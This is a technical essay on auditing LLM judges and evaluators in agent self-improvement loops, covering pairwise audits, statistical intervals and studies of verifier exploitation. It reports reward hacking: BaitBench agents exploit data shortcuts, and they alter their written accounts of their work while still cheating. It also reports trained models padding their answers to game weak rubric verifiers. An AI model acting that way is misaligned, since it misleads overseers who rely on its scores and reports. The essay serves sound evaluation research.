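A reviewer can do well on human-written papers and still be too generous to machine-written ones. One reviewer, produced by a baseline search called HGM-H, accepted 45% of human papers but 64–86% of the papers from three automated writers. Iacob and colleagues interpret the difference as self-preference.

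To correct it, they collected the machine-written papers that the displaced reviewer had accepted. In the next epoch, candidate reviewers earned credit both for rejecting these papers and for judging the anchor correctly. The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of human papers and 29–31% of papers from the system's own writers.

The correction made the reviewer less accurate on human papers. Its predecessor was right on 84 of 100 test papers and accepted 42. The new reviewer was right on 80 and accepted 32. Half of the papers deserved acceptance, so these figures imply the following:

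| | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Good papers accepted, of 50 | 38 (TPR 0.76) | 31 (TPR 0.62) |
| Weak papers accepted, of 50 | 4 (FPR 0.08) | 1 (FPR 0.02) |
| Discrimination | 0.68 | 0.60 |

For a loop, having fewer false passes may be worth this loss. But the method assumes that the collected papers deserved rejection, though no human reviewer saw them. A reviewer that rejected good and bad machine-written papers alike would have scored just as well. Equal acceptance rates are the right target only if the two groups of papers are equally good.

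### Who scored the Red Queen results?

The coding results have the strongest outside check, because software tests graded the final agents on held-out tasks. During the search, a co-evolving code reviewer had provided a second signal alongside the tests. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software engineering tasks, the Red Queen coder passed 82.1% of 28 held-out tasks and the HGM-H coder passed 75.0%, a difference of two tasks. On Polyglot, a benchmark of shorter programming exercises in several languages, the Red Queen coder passed 71.7% of 166 tasks and the HGM-H coder passed 69.9%, a difference of three tasks. Chance could account for either difference, since both are small and each comes from a single search per method.

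No test can grade a scientific paper in this way, so Iacob and colleagues used a panel of four LLM reviewers. Each writer produced 100 papers. The table compares the writers after searches of similar cost.

| Reviewer | Accepts from HGM-H writer | Accepts from Red Queen writer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt from the company Sakana | 1% | 2% |
| Published reviewer from an earlier system | 12% | 43% |
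| Reviewer evolved by HGM-H | 64% | 81% |
| Red Queen's corrected reviewer | 10% | 29% |
| Mean | 21.8% | 38.8% |

One of the four reviewers came from the same search as the Red Queen writer. Without it, the means are 25.7% and 42.0%, so the advantage does not depend on that reviewer. But all four reviewers run on GPT-5.5, the model that also wrote the papers. Their instructions and code differ, but any bias from the model could affect all four. Their acceptance rates for the same Red Queen papers range from 2% to 81%, so the average depends heavily on which reviewers are in the panel.

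The baseline may also have been weak. HGM-H used the fixed Sakana prompt to guide its writer, and that prompt accepted 1% of the writer's final papers. An evaluator that rejects almost everything gives a search few successes to build on. The result is good evidence that an evolved reviewer can be more useful to a search than the Sakana prompt, but much weaker evidence that an evolved reviewer leads to papers a scientist would accept.

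Removing the system's own judge made more difference in mathematics. Three graders marked each agent's proofs for 20 Olympiad problems on a scale from 0 to 7. The best Red Queen agent averaged 4.33, ahead of 4.07 for a human-designed proof-writing system. When Iacob and colleagues left out the grader that had evolved alongside their agent, the agent scored 4.03 and the human-designed system 4.08, so the small lead had come from that grader. The agent still beat the HGM-H agent, which scored 3.60.

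### Checking evaluators without labels

Human labels let the Red Queen search reject a new evaluator without relying on a model's judgment. Many tasks have no such labels, and some systems revise their graders without them. *DUET* (Gao, Pal and colleagues, 2026) revises a grader in odd-numbered rounds and the agent it grades in even-numbered ones. A model reads the grader's reports and the agent's work, then makes a limited number of edits to the grader's instructions. *DUET* uses a labelled validation set only to pick the best versions of the agent and the grader and to decide when to stop, not to guide these edits.

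*Verify by Doing* adds a review before a new evaluator takes over. The method works within a single task and carries nothing it has learned over to the next. The agent makes two attempts per round for three rounds. An evaluator inspects the results with tools and records what it has observed, which requirements are met and what remains uncertain. In one task, the agent had to prepare a budget workbook with correct expense totals and after-tax revenue. The first checks covered only labels and headers, but a revised evaluator retrieved the figures needed to recompute the totals.

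When an editing model proposes a new evaluator, the old and new evaluators inspect the same attempts. The reviewer compares their reports for supporting evidence, relevant criteria and counterexamples. It makes the comparison twice, swapping the order of the reports, and the new evaluator replaces the old one only if it wins both times.

A separate rule governs changes to the agent. A revised agent is adopted only if it produces a new output that beats both the round's other attempts and the current best output, again in both orders. The output must be new because a better evaluator may select an earlier attempt that was already right, which improves the answer but isn't evidence that the revised agent is better.

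In the clearest test of the evaluators, each one chose from the same six attempts at every task in AutomationBench, a set of 600 office workflow tasks. The initial evaluator's choices passed 31.2% of the tasks, and the evolved evaluator's passed 35.8%. Since both chose from the same attempts, the gain came from better selection.

The experiments also tested versions of the method with parts removed. In one version, the evaluator could read the record of the agent's work but could not make new inspections. In another, it could make new inspections, but its procedures never changed. The table gives average pass rates for AutomationBench and for a set of 97 banking conversations, and average rubric scores for 133 professional tasks from the benchmark GDPval.

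| | AutomationBench | Banking | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 22.3% | 35.1% | 70.8% |
| Best of six, initial evaluator | 31.2% | 40.5% | 76.8% |
| Full method | 37.0% | 49.5% | 82.4% |
| Without new inspections | 34.3% | 46.0% | 80.5% |
| Without evaluator changes | 35.4% | 47.1% | 81.1% |
| With external feedback | 42.6% | 56.4% | 83.6% |

Removing inspections lowered scores by 1.9 to 3.5 points, and freezing the evaluator lowered them by 1.3 to 2.4. Each figure is an average of three runs, and many of the differences are no larger than the typical variation between runs, though they are in the same direction on all three benchmarks. More than half of the gain over a single attempt on AutomationBench came from making six attempts and choosing among them with the initial evaluator.

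The last row comes from a search that had access to the benchmark's own scores while improving the agent and choosing its outputs. It beat the method without feedback by 5.6, 6.9 and 1.2 points, so the method without feedback retained about 72%, 68% and 91% of the search's gain over one attempt. These retained-lift figures are not directly comparable with Double Ratchet's 88–110%, because the two methods here used different algorithms, whereas Zhang and colleagues kept the same loop and changed only the signal.

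*Verify by Doing* also outscored an adapted Red Queen search on AutomationBench, 37.0% to 33.7%. The adapted version lacked labelled anchors, the original system's main safeguard, so the comparison did not test the full original system.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash acted as agent, evaluator and reviewer, so all three could make the same mistake. In one finance task, the evaluator treated a file's timestamp as a business date and selected a failing output. On AutomationBench, the method rejected 89.3% of the agent changes that made the output worse, but about 22% of the changes it accepted also made it worse, excluding ties.

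The final scores did come from outside the loop. Programs checked the state of the applications and the bank's database, and GPT-5.6 Sol graded the professional tasks using official rubrics and experts' work. These checks came after the run, so they could measure the mistakes but not correct them.

### After a failed audit

An audit fails when the evaluation signal has risen but the auditing judge does not find the new outputs better. The developer should then stop promoting new versions and read some of the disputed pairs, because the auditing judge may be wrong. If the judge is right, the next step depends on whether its objections share a cause.

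A specific fault calls for a repair, and in Double Ratchet one new detector was enough. Rubrics can be repaired in a similar way. *SkillCoach* (2026) keeps numbered versions of a rubric for judging how agents use their skills, and accepts a proposed change only after it passes validation checks. A separate verifier checks the task's outcome, so changing the rubric cannot change what counts as success. The version numbers later help the developer find every score that a faulty rubric produced.

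A repair to an evaluator needs testing on good outputs as well as bad ones. A detector for stock phrases, for example, may stop an agent from padding its reports but also penalise a sound report that uses one. The developer should not choose between repairs by how much they raise the agent's score, since the easiest way to raise it is to lower the evaluator's standards.

If nobody can describe a pattern in the mistakes, replacing the evaluator is safer than adding more exceptions. The Red Queen rule is a reasonable starting point. It compares the old and new evaluators on the same anchor and keeps the old one unless the new one does better. The test should also include the outputs that misled the old evaluator. Unlike Iacob and colleagues' pool of accepted papers, these outputs should have labels that a person has checked, so that the new evaluator gets no credit for rejecting good work.

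Repairing or replacing a faulty evaluator doesn't undo the decisions it has already made. It may have kept skills that exploit it and discarded lower-scoring versions that don't. Those versions need new scores, and so does the agent from before the loop began, because the best version may be an old one. Re-scoring takes much less work if the outputs were stored. A developer who kept only the winning version can't go back to an earlier one.

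The repaired system then needs an audit on new tasks. Suppose a developer tries 20 repairs, none of which makes the agent better, and audits each on 100 decided pairs. Each repair's true win rate is 50%, but if the results vary independently, the best of the 20 will show about 59% on average. If the developer chose that repair and reported its 59%, the apparent progress would be due to luck. Reusing the same tasks for later audits would make this worse, because each repair responds to what the judge criticized in the outputs on those tasks.

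Iacob and colleagues guard against this by dividing their data into three parts. The meta-agent can see results from the first, the search uses the second to choose agents and evaluators, and the third stays unused until the search is over. If a developer continues after a failed audit, the tasks used in that audit are no longer held out. A developer who expects several rounds of repair therefore needs to set aside several batches of tasks in advance and use each for only one audit. If the repair followed the auditing judge's written objections, a different judge should carry out the next audit, because the first, like PROCTOR's Teacher, has helped shape what it would grade.

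## How is a pairwise audit carried out?

A pairwise audit compares the work of an agent's old and new versions, one task at a time. The old version is normally the agent from before the improvement loop began, because two versions from inside the loop may use the same tricks. The procedure has nine steps.

1. Freeze both versions, including their models, instructions, skills, tools and settings. Freeze the judge's model and prompt too, and decide in advance how many pairs to collect and how to count ties.
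2. Draw fresh tasks of the kind the agent will face in use, none of which the loop or an earlier audit has used. Run both versions on every task with the same limits on time and cost.
3. Hide which version produced which output. Call the outputs A and B, and remove version names, dates and file paths that give the answer away.
4. Choose what the judge sees, and show it the same kinds of evidence for both versions.
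5. Ask the judge which output is better, allowing a tie, then ask again with the order swapped.
6. Count a win only if the same version wins in both orders. Treat ties and verdicts that change with the order as undecided.
7. Count the wins, losses and undecided pairs.
8. Compute an interval for the win rate that allows for the number of separate tasks.
9. Read a sample of pairs by hand, including some where the judge and the evaluation signal disagree.

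The judge's prompt belongs in step 1 because its wording can affect the result. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) reworded the prompt for two OpenAI judges without changing its meaning, and the majority verdict changed in a quarter of cases. The test covered only ten questions and two older models. Even so, a developer who tries several prompts and keeps the one with the best result is also choosing the result.

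### Counting the verdicts

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs, each from a different task. The new version wins 46, the old version wins 14, and 40 are undecided. The new version's win rate among decided pairs is 46/60, or 77%.

Sixty pairs are a small sample, so the win rate needs an interval. The Wilson interval is a standard choice for a percentage:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

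where p is the win rate, n is the number of decided pairs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Here it runs from about 65% to 86%. It is well above 50%, so luck in the choice of tasks is an unlikely explanation for the new version's lead. The interval says nothing about whether the judge prefers the right things.

If each undecided pair counts as half a win, the new version scores (46 + 20)/100, or 66%, with an interval of roughly 59% to 73%. Both percentages are correct. The 77% is how often the judge favours the new version when it has a consistent preference, while the 66% covers all the tasks, including those where the judge found no difference or had no consistent preference.

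A report that gives only the 77% omits how many pairs were undecided. Another audit might have 74 wins, 22 losses and only 4 undecided pairs. Its win rate would also be 77% among decided pairs, but 76% if each undecided pair counted as half a win. The two audits show quite different improvements, so a report needs to give both percentages and the undecided share. The same applies to Double Ratchet's 77%.

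It also helps to record ties separately from verdicts that changed when the order of the outputs was swapped. Many ties suggest that the outputs are about equally good or that the judge can't detect the difference. Many changed verdicts suggest that the order influences the judge more than the outputs do.

Chance can still affect the result when a judge sees each pair in both orders. If the judge has no preference and guesses each time, the same version will win both times in half the pairs. Those pairs look decided, but they split evenly between the versions and pull the win rate towards 50%.

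### Repeated questions and repeated tasks

Yagubyan measured how much verdicts vary by asking each judge to compare the same two answers 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the most common one. Most tasks were much more stable, but 28% of all tasks had a rate above 20%, and one reached 56%. The order of the answers was random, so some of the variation may come from the order rather than chance. Yagubyan also chose pairs of answers of similar quality, which makes this a hard test.

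A majority vote of several verdicts varies less than a single verdict. In Yagubyan's data, it took 11 verdicts on average for the majority to match the 50-verdict majority 95% of the time. Temperature controls the randomness of the judge's replies, and setting it to zero reduced the variation but did not eliminate it.

A pair counts as one result, however many times the judge compares its two outputs. Fifty verdicts on one pair show the judge's preference between those outputs, but almost nothing about how the agents would do on another task. Entering them as 50 results would make the interval far too narrow.

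Running both agents several times on the same task causes a milder version of this problem. The outputs differ, but if the new version has learned a trick that suits the task, it will tend to win every time. A common approximation for the effective number of pairs is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of pairs per task and ρ is the correlation between verdicts on the same task. Suppose the 60 decided pairs in the invented example came from only 12 tasks, with five pairs each, and ρ was 0.5. They would be worth about 20 independent pairs, and the interval would widen from 65–86% to about 55–90%.

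In practice nobody knows ρ, so resampling the tasks is easier. The developer draws tasks at random from the audit, allowing repeats, keeps all of each task's pairs, and recalculates the win rate. After repeating this a thousand or more times, the developer takes the middle 95% of the win rates as the interval. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) computes intervals this way, with 1,000 resamples of the prompts.

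### Comparing outputs or scoring them separately

An audit could instead score each output separately and compare the averages, but comparing outputs in pairs is often easier for the judge. The differences are visible side by side, and the judge doesn't have to decide what a 7 out of 10 means and apply that standard consistently across hundreds of tasks. *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) cites earlier work in which comparisons matched human preferences better than direct scores did.

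Landesberg tested both methods on the same 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers, with GPT-5 as the judge. Each answer had a reference quality score. The judge could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, so many pairs tied.

| | Separate scores | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Tied pairs | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement with the reference, ties excluded | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Agreement with ties counted as half | 60.5% | 80.6% |
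| Possible gain recovered | 21.1% | 61.2% |

The last row measures how much the chosen answers improved on random picks, as a share of the improvement perfect choices would have made. The two agreement rows show again why ties matter, because scoring answers separately looks almost as good as comparing them when ties are left out.

Most of the improvement came from 3,662 pairs in which the scores tied although the reference favoured one answer. When the judge compared these answers directly, it nearly always chose one, and 78.5% of its choices were right.

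Some of the 7,000 pairs were easy, because 500 included a deliberately unhelpful answer. Scoring answers separately also worked better than comparing them in a stricter test, where the judge had to find the best of four answers on a limited budget. An audit of two versions is closer to the test in which comparison worked better.

### When comparison exaggerates small differences

Pairwise comparison can draw a judge's attention to differences that shouldn't matter. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, took pairs of answers to MT-Bench questions and had a model rewrite the answer that the judge had liked less. The model was told to make it more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing the facts or correcting any mistakes. The judge's preference then flipped in about 35% of cases when it compared the two answers directly, and in about 9% when it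 scored them separately.

The judges also rarely called a tie when two answers were equally good. Tripathi and colleagues built pairs in which both answers followed every formatting instruction, and asked the judges to consider only those instructions. The judges called a tie in only 2.4% to 7.3% of cases when comparing the answers directly, but gave both the same score in 84.6% to 93.2% of cases when scoring them separately. The judges were open Llama and Qwen models from 2024. The team had already combined the verdicts from both orders, so swapping the order of the answers does not solve this problem.

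Part of the difference may arise because separate scores are coarse. A judge that gives nearly every answer the same score will seldom change its preference, whether the change in the answer is cosmetic or real. But coarse scores can't explain the whole difference. In another test, where one answer followed formatting rules and the other broke them, making the worse answer more assertive sharply reduced the judges' accuracy in comparisons but hardly affected their separate scores. Formatting rules are easy to check one answer at a time, so assertiveness may affect separate scores more when judges assess a research report.

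Yagubyan found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's models. The judges often consistently picked a winner even when their own average scores for the two answers differed by only 0.19 or 0.36 points out of 10. Yagubyan had no reference scores, so these choices could reflect real differences that the judges' scores missed, as in most of Landesberg's tied pairs, or they could be reactions to style.

This matters for audits because improvement loops often change an agent's style. A sensible design uses pairwise comparison for the main result and separate scores as a check. If the new version wins most comparisons but the two versions score about the same, the developer should read those pairs before claiming an improvement. The rewriting test is also worth repeating on a few of the old version's outputs. If the judge prefers them once they imitate the new version's style, some of the new version's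 wins probably come from style.

Separate scores also help the developer judge whether either output is good enough, which a comparison cannot show because the better of two bad reports still wins. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) similarly argues that scoring matters most where a task calls for an absolute judgement, as in grading students' work.

### The pairwise validator

*Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses comparison for a different purpose, putting the judge inside the improvement loop to decide which changes to keep. Most of the experiments use GEPA as the loop, and the aim is to avoid its score on each small batch of tasks, because that score requires labelled examples.

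At each step, the current agent (the parent) and the revised one (the child) work on the same three training examples. A frozen language model, the validator, compares their outputs for each example. The loop accepts the child if it wins at least two of the three comparisons. With only three comparisons, if the validator picks the worse output 30% of the time, independently for each example, a worse child still has a 22% chance of acceptance.

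Four variants keep GEPA's usual method of choosing the next parent, which relies on labelled validation examples. In the simplest, the validator is given only the task and the two outputs. Two others add three solved examples, one variant with their scores and the other without. In Adaptive Focus, a language model reviews recent decisions every ten steps and sets the validator to judge accuracy, the soundness of the reasoning or overall quality.

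The other two variants choose parents with Elo ratings, which come from chess. Every agent starts at 1600. A new child plays its parent and three other agents from the pool on the three examples, so it takes part in 12 comparisons. If R is the child's rating and R′ its opponent's, the child's expected result is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R′ − R)/400)).

After each comparison, its rating changes by

k × c × (S − E),

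where S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The opponent's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction. Agents with higher ratings are more likely to become parents. In Soft Elo, k is 32 and c is the average probability that the agent gave to the words of its previous response. If two agents are both at 1600 and c is 0.8, a win moves the child up 12.8 points. This weight measures the agent's confidence in its own wording and not the validator's confidence in the verdict. Plain Elo sets c to 1 and k to 64.

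Liu and colleagues compared the six variants with ordinary GEPA on four tasks and five agent configurations, for 20 rows of results. The tasks were answering questions that need several facts (HotpotQA), checking claims (HoVer), following precise instructions (IFBench) and removing private information (PUPA). Their main result is that the best variant in each row matched or beat GEPA.

That test is easier than it sounds. If all seven methods were equally good and their scores differed only by luck, the best of the six variants would still beat GEPA in six rows out of seven, or about 17 of 20. A developer also has to choose one variant before seeing the test scores. Comparing each variant with GEPA separately gives a more useful picture:

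| Variant | Rows won, tied, lost | Average difference | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 11, 1, 8 | +0.2 points | −8.0 |
| Examples without scores | 8, 0, 12 | −1.2 | −15.0 |
| Examples with scores | 13, 1, 6 | +3.1 | −5.1 |
| Adaptive Focus | 17, 0, 3 | +3.2 | −13.2 |
| Plain Elo | 11, 2, 7 | +0.7 | −17.8 |
| Soft Elo | 12, 1, 7 | +0.6 | −17.7 |

Adaptive Focus and the variant that shows the validator scored examples both perform well. The two Elo variants, which remove the most labels from the loop, are on average not meaningfully better than GEPA. With Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, Soft Elo scored 59.3 and GEPA scored 77.0. Liu and colleagues ran Soft Elo on this task 12 more times with different settings and random seeds, and it never reached 77.0. Using Claude Haiku 4.5 or Gemma-4 as the validator instead did not help.

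The other differences are harder to interpret because the test sets have only 30 to 50 items and most results come from one run. With the same settings, Soft Elo's HotpotQA score ranged from 57.6 to 68.4 across three seeds.

Labels may also have played a larger role than the title suggests. Liu and colleagues report the test score of whichever version did best on the labelled validation set, even for the Elo variants. In their appendix, the validator runs after GEPA's own check that the score on the three examples has improved. If the experiments ran that way, the validator added a filter to the task score but did not replace it. The validator also judged each pair of outputs only once, so a bias towards the output in one position could have affected which changes it accepted.

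Five experiments in improving programs, each run with two validators, test comparison against scoring more directly. A loop that used comparisons and no task score beat one guided by the same validator's separate scores in eight of ten cases and tied in one. It did worse than the loop with the full task score in six of the ten.

A validator used this way is no longer an auditing judge, because the loop optimises for its verdicts. If it favours assertive answers, the loop selects for them, and an audit by the same judge would probably approve the result. Liu and colleagues could detect Soft Elo's failure on HotpotQA only because they had a separate test with known answers.

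A record of accepted changes does not show that the final agent beats the original. Each new version only has to beat the version it was derived from, and a judge's preferences can be circular. Tripathi and colleagues found that Llama 3 judges preferred A to B and B to C, but not A to C, in 7.6% to 10.8% of the samples from one dataset. An audit should therefore compare the final version directly with the original.

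### What should the judge see?

The best evidence depends on what could have gone wrong. A final report may be enough to show that an argument is unclear, but not that the agent copied the answer from an old file, as in Wahi's contract tests.

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) show their judges much more than the final output in *BAITBENCH*. In this benchmark, an agent receives a table of data and must build a program that makes predictions. Each dataset contains a shortcut that raises the score on a public test set but fails on a held-out set that the agent never sees. In one task, rows from the same source, such as a user, appear in both the training data and the public test set, so the agent can look up that source's average in the training data instead of learning a general rule. The lookup doesn't help on the held-out set, which contains only new sources.

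The judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, receive:

- a record of the files the agent read and wrote
- its calls to the scoring program
- the final code and the agent's written summary
- scores on the public and held-out sets, which the experimenters recompute themselves.

Prasad and colleagues' judges classify one run at a time, but a pairwise audit can use the same kinds of evidence. On average, the judges found reward hacking in 57.1% of runs. The runs they flagged typically had a much larger drop in performance on held-out data. In the two tasks with numerical predictions, the median increase in error was 1.005 for flagged runs and 0.012 for the rest. Prasad and colleagues point out that this difference doesn't independently validate the judges, because they had seen the held-out scores.

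The record of the agent's actions mattered most in a task with random labels, where no honest method could do better than chance. Both judges flagged 41 runs of this task. In every one they relied on the agent's actions, because the final code did not show the exploit directly and would have given a judge little reason to object on its own.

BaitBench also gave its judges a prompt that named the shortcut in each kind of task and explained that the held-out data removed it. An auditor of a real system would lack this information. Finding an unknown shortcut in a long record is harder, so these results don't show how often a judge would succeed without the hint.

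An agent's own account of its work can mislead a judge, so it should never be the only evidence. In BaitBench, an extra instruction not to use shortcuts often changed the account without changing the behaviour. In 238 matched pairs of runs, the agent cheated both with and without the instruction, but the share of runs in which it openly questioned its method rose from 9.7% without the instruction to 26.5% with it. An auditor who grades the explanation could mistake this for better behaviour.

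More evidence can also reveal which version is which, for example when a record mentions a newly evolved skill. One solution is to ask a judge model for a verdict on the outputs alone, then show the same model the full records in a separate conversation. If the verdict changes, the developer can look for the reason in the records. Numbers should come from the auditor's own tests, as in BaitBench, and not from the agent's summary.

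### Reading pairs by hand

In the last step, a person checks two samples of pairs, deciding on each pair before seeing the judge's verdict. A random sample estimates how often the person agrees with the judge. A sample of pairs where the judge and the evaluation signal disagree is better for finding out why they disagree, but its error rate doesn't apply to the whole audit. If the person agrees with the judge on 27 of 30 random pairs, the 95% interval for the true agreement rate is about 74% to 97%, so the judge could still be making many mistakes.

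Prasad and colleagues' check illustrates why agreement between judges cannot replace this work. Their two judges agreed on 93.6% of all runs. The team then labelled 31 cases by hand, mostly difficult ones, without seeing the verdicts. In 23 of these cases, the judges agreed with each other and the human label was clear. The human label matched the judges' verdict in 18 of the 23. In the other five, two judges from different companies had reached the same verdict and the human label contradicted it. The sample is too small and too selective to give an overall error rate.

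## What have stronger judges found when they re-graded trained models?

When stronger judges re-grade a model trained against a weaker judge, they typically find some real improvement at first, then a period when only the training score keeps rising. The most detailed evidence comes from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the AI data company Scale AI. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to answer medical and scientific questions. An LLM judge, called the training verifier, scored each answer against a rubric for that question, and that score was the reward.

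For each subject, the team trained one model with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B. Three auditing judges from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded answers from checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). The judges used the same rubrics and prompt as the verifier, so any difference in the marks comes from the model doing the grading. Their verdicts were never used in the reward.

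Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority vote on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% in both subjects. In science, GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit on 19.8% of all criteria and wrongly refused it on 4.4%.

### The exploitation rate

A rising reward can mix real improvement with undeserved credit. To separate them, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at criteria that the verifier had just begun to credit. Every 25 training steps, the model answered the same 300 test questions in its subject. For each criterion, N is 1 if the verifier credits it now but did not at the previous checkpoint, J is 1 if all three judges reject it, and w is its weight in the rubric. Then

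exploitation rate = Σ wNJ / Σ wN.

Suppose the verifier newly credits four criteria with weights of 3, 2, 2 and 1. All three judges reject the criteria with weights 3 and 1, two judges reject one of the criteria with weight 2, and no judge rejects the other. The exploitation rate counts only unanimous rejections, so it is 4/8, or 50%. If two rejections were enough, it would be 6/8, or 75%.

The rate counts a credit as undeserved only if every judge rejects the answer, so a single lenient judge can make the rate too low. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore call their rates lower bounds. That holds only if the judges don't all reject the same good answers, which would push the rate up.

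| | Weak verifier, start to end of training | Strong verifier, range during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% → 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% → 75% | 19–28% |

With the weak verifier, the panel judged about two-thirds of the newly credited weight in medicine to be undeserved by the end of training. This share also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points for the models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. With the strong verifier, it showed no upward trend.

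The rate can rise because the model gets more undeserved credit or because it makes fewer real gains, and both may have happened here. Training with the weak verifier did improve the medical model by the panel's standard, but most of the benefit came early. The panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450.

The panel's grades sometimes differ from those of human experts. Mahmoud and colleagues tested the panel on about 3,200 criteria in each subject that experts had marked as passed or failed. They measured macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies passes and how well it identifies failures. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. Requiring the panel to be unanimous gave 80.5 in medicine and 80.3 in science, no better than its best single members.

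GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and 80.1, about the same as the panel. The human labels support the panel over the weak verifier, but they don't show that the panel is right when it disagrees with the strong verifier. Some of the 15–28% in the strong-verifier column may be the panel's mistakes. Because the experts marked answers from older GPT-4 models, their labels are also weak evidence of how well any judge handles answers shaped by training to score well.

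HealthBench, an external benchmark, gives some support to the panel's verdict. It tests models on medical conversations using criteria written by physicians, and here GPT-4.1 did the grading. The original model scored 0.214. The model trained with the weak verifier peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The model trained with the strong verifier reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still at 0.316 at step 450. Both trained models finished well above the original.

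The two judges used by Yang and colleagues diverged in much the same way. In medicine, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240, while the training judge's reached 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. The training judge was stricter than the stronger judge on at most 3.1% of criteria. The two studies are only partly independent, because both involve Scale AI researchers, use GPT-4o-mini as the weak judge and take training rubrics from the same collection.

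### How a verifier gives undeserved credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the verifier gave credit but none of the three judges did. GPT-5.4 described the reason for each case in one sentence, and the team grouped these descriptions into three types. One of the study's medical criteria requires the answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, leading to hemodilution (thinner blood). The examples below are invented answers to that criterion.

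| Type of error | Share of cases | Invented answer that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | "Plasma volume increases more than red cell mass," with no mention of hemodilution |
| Treating an implied point as stated | 34.6% | "Blood becomes more dilute in pregnancy," from which the verifier infers the cause |
| Accepting something merely related | 29.4% | "Pregnancy changes the circulation in many ways" |

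The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. This suggests that a developer could look for these errors in a small sample before training. However, the proportions may look stable partly because GPT-5.4 wrote all the descriptions and was also one of the judges that had refused the credit.

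### A check that needs no judge

Grading every checkpoint with three frontier models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a cheaper measure, the self-internalisation gap, which uses only the probabilities that the policy assigns to its own words.

The policy first writes ten answers to each question with the rubric included in its instructions. It then calculates how probable each answer is with the rubric and without it. If ℓ is the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), the gap is

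Δ = average of (ℓ without rubric − ℓ with rubric).

If the averages are −1.3 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, Δ is −0.4. A value closer to zero means that the policy, without seeing the rubric, has become more likely to write the kind of answer it would write with it. Those answers are a useful target because the panel rated them highly throughout training. In the medical run with the weak verifier, they scored between 0.75 and 0.83, while the policy's ordinary answers never scored above 0.38.

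In all four runs, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The weak verifier's own score kept rising until the end or nearly the end, so it gave no useful signal to stop. Stopping late lowered the panel's score modestly. In medical runs with three sizes of policy, the panel's score was 0.45 to 1.81 points below its best when the checkpoint was chosen by the weak verifier's score, and at most 0.13 points below when it was chosen by the gap.

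The method requires access to the policy's probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. It also takes the rubric as its standard, so a model that has fully absorbed a bad rubric would have a small gap.

### Judges with and without the rubric

The exploitation rate measures the grader's errors but not the rubric's omissions. To look for omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues had the same panel judge answers without the rubric. They used 500 questions to compare the original model with the final medical model trained under the strong verifier.

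Three judge models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they graded with the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they graded without it. These percentages cover the 432 questions on which neither majority vote was a tie.

| | Without the rubric, original wins | Without the rubric, trained model wins |
|---|---|---|
| With the rubric, original wins | 51 | 8 |
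| With the rubric, trained model wins | 304 | 69 |

The two methods picked the same winner on only 120 questions, or 27.8%. On 304 other questions, the trained model won when graded with the rubric and lost when graded without it. A better grader could not have corrected this, because the grader was the same in both cases.

The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7, both overall and on five qualities. They saw each pair of answers in both orders, and the team averaged the results.

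| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The design of the rubrics is a plausible explanation. Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require correctness or the absence of a fault carried 8.6%. A rubric's author can easily require three symptoms but would struggle to list every false or irrelevant statement that an answer might add. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for correctness and absence fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The biggest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, and the answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

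The judges without the rubric preferred the original model to the trained one in all four training runs. Using the strong verifier, a more accurate grader, reduced the loss in overall quality but did not eliminate it. By this standard outside the rubric, the loss fell from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science.

The reversal was weaker on HealthBench questions. The two methods agreed on 58.5% of questions without ties, and the judges without the rubric rated the trained model only 0.24 points lower overall. HealthBench's rubrics give more weight (22.5%) to correctness and the absence of faults, which fits the omission explanation. The trained model's answers were also much shorter there, at about 3,400 characters, so length could explain some of the difference.

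### Do judges without a rubric have tastes of their own?

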